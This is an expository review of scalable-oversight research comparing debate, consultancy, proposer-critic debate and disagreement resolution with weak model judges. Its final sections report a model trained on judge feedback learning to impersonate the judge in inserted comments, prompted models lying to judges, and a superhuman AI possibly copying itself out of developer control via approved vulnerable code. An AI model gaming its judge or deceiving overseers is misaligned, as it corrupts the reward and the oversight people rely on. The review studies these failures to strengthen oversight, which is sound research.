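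*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* found a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, where judges' ratings rose with general capability and debaters' ratings stayed flat.

In earlier work on QuALITY, Khan's team rated 20 debaters built from four models and found that both the truth advantage and the judge's accuracy rose with a debater's rating. Kenton and colleagues saw a smaller and less consistent improvement with stronger debaters. They call it a weakly positive sign for debate and suspect that the earlier finding may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

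Their design also made a trend harder to see. Two of the five debaters were the same model with different numbers of drafts. If the pairings were spread evenly, each debater argued in about 77 of the reading debates, so its win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points, or nearly 100 rating points. Models also can't show skill at rebuttal in one-turn debates.

Ratings may also reflect the judge's preferences. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. Kenton and colleagues speculate that judges prefer text from their own family of models, much as models are known to favour their own output. Gemma 7B's ratings rose relative to the others when Gemini 1.0 Pro judged, which would fit this idea because both are Google models. But Khan's team found no clear sign that judges gave higher rankings to debaters built on the judge's own base model.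 A family preference would not affect accuracy when a model debates a copy of itself, because both sides would benefit equally. It would distort the ratings, though, and with only five debaters, one distorted rating can hide or create a trend.

People may also rank debaters differently from models. Model judges rated Khan's team's main debater 141 and two weaker models 79 and −60. Human judges were less accurate when the weaker models debated, but about equally accurate with each of the two, even though the rating gap between them was more than twice the gap between the better one and the main debater. The team concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

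### Settings that made little difference

Kenton and colleagues also varied the debate procedure, using assigned sides and Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater.

| Setting | Default | Alternative | Judge accuracy with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, in debate and consultancy | Three | One | No significant change |
| Drafts per debate turn | Best of four | One | No substantial drop |
| Worked examples in the judge's prompt | None | Six | No significant improvement |
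| Judge's written reasoning | None | Before the answer | Unchanged or lower |
| Debate turns | Simultaneous | Alternating | No significant change |
| Order of the two answers | One random order | Both orders | No significant change |

These tests could detect only fairly large effects. If a new setting switched the judge between right and wrong answers on a fifth of the questions, accuracy would have to change by about 3.5 points on the closed tasks and 4.5 on the reading tasks to be significant. GPT-3.5's gain from debate on the closed tasks was probably only about four points, so a setting could have nearly doubled or nearly cancelled that gain without the tests detecting it.

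In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, the range from GPT-5.2's gain to Claude Sonnet 4's loss suggests that the choice of judge can matter more than this.

### Rounds and drafts

In debate theory, the honest side needs later rounds to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. If one round works as well as three, the judge gains little from the rebuttals. In Khan's study, GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate after the second round. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found in 2026 that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference.

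Kenton and colleagues call their result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. They add that training might teach debaters to use later rounds to attack their opponent's earlier claims, which prompted models may do poorly. But in the failed PrOntoQA debates, the judge overlooked a flaw that a debater had already pointed out. More rounds, or debaters who use them better, would help such a judge only if they also made the flaw easier to check.

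Best-of-4, the stand-in for training, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's persuasiveness rating but did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues count this mildly against debate, because developers who train debaters to win need both to improve. But accuracy did not fall, whereas Khan's team found that selecting more persuasive drafts in consultancy made the judge less accurate.

Choosing the best of four drafts is also a weak substitute for training. If draft quality follows a bell curve and the selector ranks drafts perfectly, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation better than a typical draft. The best of 16, which Khan's team used, is about 1.8 standard deviations better.

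The two teams also chose drafts differently. Khan's team found that accuracy rose faster with more drafts when the judge model also selected them. In the 2024 comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro selected the drafts for every judge because the team expected it to be the best at comparing them. Some of its choices may not have suited GPT-3.5 or Gemma 7B as judges.

Because the results are flat, debates can use fewer model calls. Using one round cuts a debate from 31 calls to 11, and using one draft instead cuts it to seven.

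### Worked examples and written reasoning

The six examples in the judge's prompt showed the correct answer equally often in each position. With these examples in its prompt, Gemma 7B failed to give a valid answer after reading a debate on QuALITY, GPQA-extractive and GSM8K. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the prompt had become too long for it, since some replies made no sense.

Khan's team had more success with fewer examples and a stronger judge. GPT-4-Turbo gained about six points on QuALITY when given two to four examples, while GPT-3.5 gained nothing, and adding more than four did not help any judge. Six examples may therefore have been too many, but the two studies' results could also differ because of the judges or the tasks.

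Asking judges to write out their reasoning before answering made them less accurate or had no significant effect. This surprised Kenton and colleagues, because written reasoning often helps models on other tasks. They suggest that weak judges who write their own reasoning pay less attention to the debaters' better reasoning. If so, written reasoning should do more harm after a debate than in direct answering, where there are no debaters to ignore.

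Khan's team found something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 569 samples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. It became a better judge when trained to give only the correct answer, but a worse one when trained to reproduce the human judges' reasoning. The team thinks language models find it hard to weigh arguments and don't learn to do it efficiently by imitating a person's reasoning.

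Written reasoning could improve GPT-4-Turbo's judging when the team sampled several verdicts and took the majority. With as few as three votes, its accuracy after debates rose by four points, which removed about a fifth of its errors. In consultancy, the same method lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Voting corrects mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, so the judge's mistakes were probably partly random after debates and more consistent when a consultant misled it.

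### Turn order and answer order

In a debate with alternating turns, Alice speaks first in each round and Bob replies, so Alice cannot answer Bob's final argument. Kenton and colleagues compared this format with simultaneous turns, using one draft per turn, and found no significant difference in accuracy. They infer that the asymmetry does not matter.

Mean accuracy is a poor way to detect this asymmetry, however, because Alice and Bob defend the right answer equally often. If speaking last helped Bob, the judge would be right more often when Bob defended the truth and less often when Alice did, and these effects would largely cancel out. The result shows that either format will do for comparing debate with other procedures, but speaking last could still be an advantage. Comparing how often Bob wins in each format would be a better test. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* alternated which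 debater opened to balance any such effect.

Model judges tend to favour one position, so Khan's team recommended judging in both orders, which doubles the computation. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders left mean accuracy unchanged and only slightly reduced its variance. The studies differ because Khan's team always put the correct answer first in their single-order runs, so a judge that tended to pick the first answer would score too high. Kenton and colleagues randomised the position, so the same tendency helped as often as it hurt, and they concluded that randomising is enough.

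Randomising the answer order keeps position bias from distorting the comparison, but the judge still makes mistakes because of it. Suppose a judge picks answer 1 on 10% of questions whatever the debaters argue, and is right 80% of the time on the rest. It scores 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77%, whether the experimenter randomises the order or averages over both orders. A developer could do better by running the judge in both orders and sending the question to a stronger judge or a person when the verdicts disagree. The judge's confidence can't reliably replace this check, because GPT-4-Turbo in Khan's study sometimes reversed its verdict after a swap and was still more than 98% confident.

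Kenton and colleagues found that position bias was often stronger in debate than in the other procedures. If so, it lowers a judge's accuracy more after a debate than in direct answering, which may partly explain why debate gained so little on the closed tasks.

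## When a critic gives a weak judge something it can use

In open debate, the antagonist has to attack the protagonist's answer even when it is right. Proposer-critic debate drops this rule. One copy of the strong model, the proposer, answers the question and defends its answer. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the answer and gives its reasons. The judge then accepts or rejects the answer. Neither copy can change its position during the exchange, but both can win if the critic agrees with a right answer.

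*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this format on tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, the setting where Kenton and colleagues had found that debate helped little or not at all. Three of the five model pairs gained a lot from the critic and two gained nothing. The researchers tried to find out why the pairs differed.

### Five pairs of models, one answer to mark

The researchers wanted tasks that a computer can mark and that strong models often fail. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver studies a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The result has to match a hidden target exactly.

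The solve rate in the table is the share of problems that a model gets right on its own. Both debaters in a pair are copies of the same model.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater's solve rate | Judge's solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% |
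| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% |

Each judge marked the proposer's answers under four conditions: alone, with the proposer's defence (open consultancy), with the critic's opening verdict and reasons, and after a full debate with two further rounds of speeches from both sides. The researchers kept the proposer's answer the same across conditions where possible. Marking the answer alone is the closest equivalent to direct answering in the 2024 study.

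Accuracy is a poor measure for this kind of marking because most of the answers are right. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%, although it has caught no mistakes. The researchers therefore use macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two scores.

For each class, precision *P* is the share of the answers the judge put in the class that belong there, and recall *R* is the share of the answers belonging there that the judge found. F1 combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The judge that accepts everything has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1 for right answers, so its F1 for that class is 1.4/1.7, or 0.82. It finds no wrong answers, so its F1 for them is 0, and its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 55 of the 70 right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but its F1 is 0.79 for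 right answers and 0.50 for wrong ones, and its macro-F1 is 0.64.

### The gains over open consultancy

The table gives each judge's macro-F1. A gain of one point is a rise of 0.01.

| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Full debate | Gain of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | +14.0 points |
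| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are significant, even after correcting for testing five pairs. The puzzle results are imprecise because there are only 120 puzzles, and the 95% interval for the Opus pair runs from about 6 to 26 points. For the last two pairs, the tests would probably have detected a gain of three to five points, so a smaller gain remains possible.

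The critic, which was allowed to agree with the first model, helped mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong answer on 18.3% of the puzzles after a consultancy and on 8.3% after a debate. This rate fell by 9.2 points for Opus 4.5 and by 7.3 points for Qwen3.5-35B. None of the three judges rejected more right answers after a debate.

Macro-F1 tends to favour a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, so consultancy could score badly simply because it makes judges approve more. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate studies raised this objection under the researchers' online account of their work. The objection is fair, but it doesn't account for the result. In reply, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, calculated the scores of judges that approve at random but as often as Qwen3.5-35B did. They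 got 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point. Plain accuracy also rose with debate, by 7.6 points for Qwen3.5-35B and by nearly 11 for each of the two puzzle judges.

The same commenter thought the format was a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. The researchers accepted that it is not adversarial. They reward the critic for being right about the answer, while the 2018 proposal rewards each debater for beating the other. Their experiments therefore don't test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

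### A critic that knows more than the judge

The judge's own ability doesn't explain which pairs gained. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight and gained 14 points, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its problems and gained nothing. The fact that checking an answer is easier than finding one doesn't explain it either, because this was true of every debater, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of problems themselves and judged answers with 76% to 91% accuracy.

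The difference between the critic's marking and the judge's unaided marking of the same answers did separate the pairs. The critic's scores below are calculated from the researchers' published error rates.

| Debater and judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer alone | Critic's lead | Judge's gain from the critic's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 19 points | 18.5 points |
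| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 18 points | 17.7 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 12 points | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1 point | 2.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | −6 points | −1.6 points |

gpt-oss-120B was a worse marker as critic than the smaller gpt-oss-20B was alone, mostly because it agreed with more wrong answers. A judge cannot learn much about the answer from such a critic, however carefully it reads.

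The last two columns match closely, and the match holds when the judge changes. The researchers gave the Qwen code debates to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. It scored 0.80 on the answer alone, which cut the critic's lead to about 5 points, and the gain from the critic's opening fell to 4.6 points. The gain of full debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge did better without debate. The debate score barely changed, at 0.83 with the weaker judge and 0.84 with the stronger.

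### Checking the critic or copying it

A judge that simply adopted the critic's verdict would also show a gain equal to the critic's lead. The researchers' other condition therefore matters. They argue that a judge benefits only if it checks the critic's objections, and gains nothing from merely summarising them.

To measure this, they had Claude Opus read judges' replies and fill in a questionnaire. One item was whether the judge had done any derivation or tracing of its own. The table shows how often judges did this when their verdict was correct.

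| Judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing checked much less once a critic was present, as if someone else had done the work for them.

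Two of the published transcripts show the difference. The task in one programming problem is to build a tree (a branching structure of linked nodes) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can reach. Given only the answer, Qwen3.5-35B tried the problem's sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved it. In the debate, the critic pointed out that a tree with *n* nodes has a total of at least 2*n* − 1. The judge rederived this minimum, made up an input with three nodes, and rejected the answer after seeing that the program built a tree with a total of 5 when asked for less.

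In the other case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the correct output was 1. The critic named that input in its last speech but misstated what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of test cases that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain. On that basis it accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

These rates are uncertain because Claude Opus was the only reviewer, no person checked its labels, and one of the judges it reviewed was a Claude Opus model. The review covered only samples of the code verdicts, so each rate also has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points, far smaller than the drop for gpt-oss-20B.

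A high checking rate also doesn't guarantee good judgement. When Qwen3.5-35B saw the answer alone, it checked in 94% of its correct verdicts, but its macro-F1 was only 0.66. The critic seems to have helped by pointing it to the right thing to check.

Elasky and colleagues found contrary evidence. On code problems, Qwen3.5-35B had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, and the other two code judges showed a similar drop. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder than average, which explains some of the drop. But the researchers concluded that much of the benefit comes from the critic being better at marking, and that the judges are "likely just rubber stamping", even though the prompt told them to verify everything for themselves.

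Both descriptions may be accurate, since a judge can go through the steps of checking and still adopt the critic's conclusion. Showing the judge only the word "agree" or "disagree", without the critic's reasons, would help to distinguish them, but none of the four conditions did this. If judges gained as much from the verdict alone, the critic's arguments would be contributing very little.

### Prompts, extra consultants and rebuttals

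About half of debate's advantage over consultancy with Qwen3.5-35B as judge came from the wording of the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to trace an example itself, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject an answer only if it found a concrete failing input, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. When the researchers deleted these instructions, the judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 after a consultancy but hardly changed after a debate. This cut debate's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and the researchers consider the lower figure more reliable. Some judges had apparently used the sceptical instructions to invent bugs in correct programs.

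The simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, though, partly because the model more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format. That pair still gained nothing from debate. The researchers did not repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points may also depend on the prompt's wording.

A debate uses more computation than a consultancy, which alone could explain the gain. To test this, the researchers gave the judges on two of the code pairs a second consultant, which produced and defended its own answer. Compared with one consultant, this changed Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 by 2.1 points, which was not significant, and significantly lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.6 points. Adding a second consultant therefore does not seem to replace a critic, at least on code. The researchers call the test preliminary and have not run it on the puzzles.

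Rebuttals did not help the judge. On the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge's verdict was the same with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of the questions. With Qwen3-4B, rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejecting to accepting, but the score did not improve. Leaving them out roughly halves the price of a debate between copies of Opus 4.6, from an estimated $1.55 per puzzle to $0.76. The researchers recommend asking a critic to check an answer once, then giving the judge the answer and the critique. They do not claim that rebuttals are useless in training, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports on reinforcement learning with a critic.

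### How far five pairs can carry the explanation

The researchers call their two conditions a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. A measure unrelated to debate would still rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose three pairs from five. The researchers examined several measures, so finding one that fits is only mild evidence. The tests with the stronger judge and the simpler prompt are better evidence for the first condition, because in both the gain shrank roughly in step with the critic's lead. The second condition has no comparable test. It failed only in pairs where the first failed too, so nobody knows how a judge that doesn't check would do with a much better critic.

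The pairs also differ in task. Both puzzle pairs gained, but only one of the three code pairs did. In every pair the critic and the judge came from the same developer, so they may share blind spots.

In June, Elasky and colleagues added results on competition mathematics.

| Debater and judge, mathematics | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
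| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

They count the gpt-oss pair as a success because debate beat consultancy by about six points. But the judge did just as well with the answer alone, so debate's lead came only from consultancy making the judge worse. Only the larger Qwen pair clearly gained from the critic. The researchers' own May paper also argued against testing on mathematics graded by the final answer, because a proposer can reach the right number through a step that neither the critic nor the judge has checked.

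Elasky and Nakasako had found the opposite result in February 2026, when they tested weaker pairs, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one. Half of the conditions had two proposers, each defending its own solution, and no critic. When both of GPT-5-mini's programs were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after two separate consultancies and 11% after a debate. A judge that hears two confident sides probably assumes that one of them is right.

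The May paper attributes much of this to ambiguous tasks and faulty tests, which can fail a reasonable program. That may be so, but the change from two rival proposers to a proposer and a critic seems to me just as important. A critic can tell the judge that an answer is wrong without offering another wrong answer in its place.

### Letting the strong models settle it

Another way to help a weak judge is to give it less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak judge cannot reliably referee between two experts. Their procedure, disagreement resolution, borrows from human mediation, in which a third party helps people find the source of their dispute.

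1. Two different strong models answer a question independently and explain their reasoning.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every concrete conflict between them, and notes which side has the better argument on each.
3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat this until they agree, for at most five turns.
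5. The judge reads their final positions and chooses an answer. It may overrule them even if they agree.

The list of conflicts is meant to lead the models to the crux, which is the disputed premise, step or sub-question that the rest of the disagreement depends on. In an example from the paper, a player has to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and the question asks for the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6. The crux is whether any calculation with 6 as an intermediate result uses all four numbers and reaches 24. In a debate, GPT-4o defended 6 for five rounds because debaters in this study have to stand by their first answer, whereas disagreement resolution allows it to abandon that answer.

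The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level subjects), and the text-only multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general benchmark. One pair of strong models was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both open models from Chinese developers. The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The team kept only questions that exactly one of the two strong models answered correctly, which left 620.

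| Procedure | Average judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Taking the stronger model's first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and benchmark, and the difference was significant in eight. The average lead was 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 but 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude.

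The low score for the judge alone makes every other procedure look better than it is. Working alone, the judge chose from the full list of options, whereas the strong models' answers narrowed the choice to two, one of which was right. Guessing between those two would score 50%, so debate, at 49.2%, gave these judges nothing beyond the two candidate answers. Gemma-3-4B averaged about 47% after debates, almost exactly its accuracy after reading debates in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues.

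Disagreement resolution did better than a coin toss, but on average slightly worse than always taking the stronger model's answer. Because a developer may not know which model is stronger, the team also ran the experiment on a reduced set of questions, on which each of the two strong models was right about half the time. On this set, disagreement resolution scored between 60% and 77% on GPQA and SuperGPQA, clearly better than trusting either model. It scored between 34% and 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, so on the hardest questions the discussion either didn't help or did harm.

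### Who changes their mind

The judge plays almost no part in disagreement resolution. The two strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the checks Jiang and colleagues report, GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The procedure's accuracy is therefore roughly the share of questions on which the two models agree on the correct answer.

That share depends on whether models give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Jiang and colleagues published how often each model kept or changed right and wrong answers, so we can calculate the chance of a switch.

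| Model | Switches when its answer is wrong | Switches when its answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o almost always gave in to the other model, whether its own answer was right or wrong. Claude was hardly better at distinguishing the two cases. Only Kimi K2 was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, and the pair that included it produced the large gains. The discussion works as its designers intended when the models can tell good arguments from bad ones. Otherwise, the model that gives in more easily adopts the other's answer.

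The team credits the success to calibration, arguing that models judged their confidence better when they ended a turn with the right answer. They converted high, medium and low confidence to probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and took the squared distance from 1 for a right answer and from 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Right answers scored about 0.07 to 0.14 and wrong ones 0.41 to 0.55. But a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 and 0.56, so these figures mostly suggest that the models were confident whatever answer they gave.

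Disagreement resolution suits weak judges best because its accuracy hardly depends on the judge's ability. If the models agree on the truth in 60% of cases, any judge that accepts their agreement scores about 60%. In a debate, a judge that can't follow the arguments scores 50%, while a better one might score 65%. In the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each benchmark, and lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. The strongest judge overall was GPT-4, added for this comparison. The team left out the other pair of models because its judges hardly differed in ability.

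Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure assumes both models try to find the truth, and add that debate is just as vulnerable to a dishonest model. I doubt that debate is as vulnerable, because an honest opponent keeps attacking the lie until the end, and the judge hears those attacks. In disagreement resolution, a liar only has to hold out until the honest model concedes, which GPT-4o usually did, and the judge then sees two experts who agree.

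The selection of questions hides another weakness. Without an answer key, a developer can find the questions on which two models disagree, but cannot exclude the ones where both are wrong. Discussion cannot produce the right answer to those questions if each model may only keep its own answer or adopt the other's. Questions on which both models start with the same wrong answer never reach the procedure, because the models do not disagree.

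### Two explanations of the 2024 results

The conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* fit the 2024 results on closed tasks quite well. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so the debaters were no stronger than the judge, and Gemma 7B may have been unable to check what it read. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judges most likely to gain. In the failed PrOntoQA debates, the judge overlooked flaws that a debater had pointed out, which looks like the same failure as gpt-oss-20B's.

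The researchers don't try to reconcile the two sets of results, and say that their diagnosis does not carry over cleanly to debates with assigned sides. Their caution is justified, because a critic that is free to agree gives the judge information just by agreeing or disagreeing. A strong model disagrees more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Assigned sides give no such signal, so the judges of 2024 could not have scored higher simply by deferring to a debater. Much of the improvement since then may therefore come from letting the judge see what the stronger model believes, and much less from better arguments.

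Jiang and colleagues instead argue that a weak judge fails because debate makes it choose between two arguments it cannot evaluate, and that neither better critics nor more rounds will change that. Their debate scores near 50% are consistent with this. But the puzzle results are a counterexample to the general claim, because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles and still marked answers very well after reading a critic. A judge can check puzzle rules against the examples and short programs against the specification, but it often has no such reference for a graduate-level chemistry question.

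The studies also seem to disagree about which judges benefit because they measure different things. Elasky's team finds that a judge needs a minimum of ability before a critic helps it, while Jiang and colleagues find that the weakest judges gain most from disagreement resolution. The minimum applies to judges that have to use an argument. In disagreement resolution they don't have to, because the stronger models agree before the judge rules. A very weak judge can accept an agreed answer as easily as a strong one, so its gain is not evidence that it has learned to supervise.

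They also differ on discussion. Rebuttals made no difference in proposer-critic debate, whereas disagreement resolution consists entirely of an exchange between the models. This is probably because Elasky's debaters aren't allowed to change position. When the rebuttals start, the judge already knows what each model thinks, and neither model can say that the other has convinced it.

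## From judge accuracy to training, human judges and wider gaps

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues measured how often a weak model picks the right answer after reading arguments by stronger models that were instructed but not trained to win. Concluding from this that debate would help people supervise advanced AI requires four assumptions: that judge accuracy is a good measure of oversight, that training models to win doesn't ruin the debates, that people can judge as the weak model did, and that the results hold when the gap between judge and debaters is much larger. Researchers have since tested all four, some far more thoroughly than others.

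### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

A judge can be accurate without supervising anything. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* illustrates this with a hypothetical procedure, OpenTrust, in which a strong model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer on more than 90% of a sample of GSM8K problems, so the OpenTrust judge would be more than 90% accurate.

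The researchers designed the agent score difference to catch this. It subtracts what a model earns by arguing for the false answer from what it earns by arguing for the true one:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability it gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the difference is zero. The model therefore gets the same reward whether it tells the truth or lies, however often it currently tells the truth.

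The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from separate runs. In consultancy, the judge may believe the true case in one run and the false case in the other. In a simultaneous debate between identical copies, both runs produce the same transcript, so the probabilities must add up to one and the measure gives the same information as the judge's own score.

The researchers also prefer the score difference because it doesn't require them to decide how often a consultant lies, as judge accuracy does. Assigning sides at random makes the baseline weak, and letting the consultant choose makes the result depend on how honest today's models are. The score difference also makes direct answering easy to include in the comparison, since a model judged by someone who ignores it gets the highest score by agreeing with whatever the judge already believes.

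For a first test, the team used 100 GSM8K problems, with wrong answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to look plausible. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The arguing models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The team replaced the logarithm with a score based on squared errors, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. On this scale, 2 means the judge always fully believes the truth and never the falsehood, and 0 means the truth has no advantage.

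| Procedure | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer, with no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate scored highest, but only by a small margin. For direct answering and simultaneous debate, the score can be converted into the average probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, which was about 81% when the judge answered alone and 85% or 86% after a debate. GPT-3.5 probably made a gain of about the same size on the closed tasks of 2024. The number of turns and the order of speaking made no significant difference.

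Consultancy did much worse than a single argument without questions, and the researchers conclude that questioning a model gives it more opportunity to mislead the judge. This may be right, but the prompts also differed, as only the consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

The measure has limits. The liar in these runs is an ordinary model prompted to lie, so the score estimates what a dishonest model would earn if it lied in the same way. The score is also an average, and the team suggests that future work should look at the worst cases, because one approved piece of vulnerable code could be enough for a superhuman AI to copy itself out of a developer's control. Most importantly, the score describes an incentive, and only training a model would show whether it follows that incentive.

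### When a model learns to exploit its judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback trains a model to produce more of the kinds of answer that a judge model scores highly. If the judge has a consistent weakness, such as overrating confident language, the model learns to exploit it. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

A Google DeepMind team that includes Kenton studied debate training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it. The problems had known answers, but in the runs with a judge the team used those answers only for measurement.

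They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If *TP* and *FN* are the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects, then

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 math problems right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.52. After more training, the model still gets 70 right but presents all its answers more persuasively, and the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. The model's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93, while the MCC falls to 0.25.

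Without a critic, the real runs went much the same way, except that the model's accuracy also fell after an early peak. The model learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in comments it inserted into its solutions. It did this in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

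In the debate runs, one model both solved the problem as proposer and wrote a short response to the solution as critic. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was right. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Under this scheme, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. The proposer still took shortcuts, but it did not learn to impersonate anyone.

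| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answers | 77.3% |

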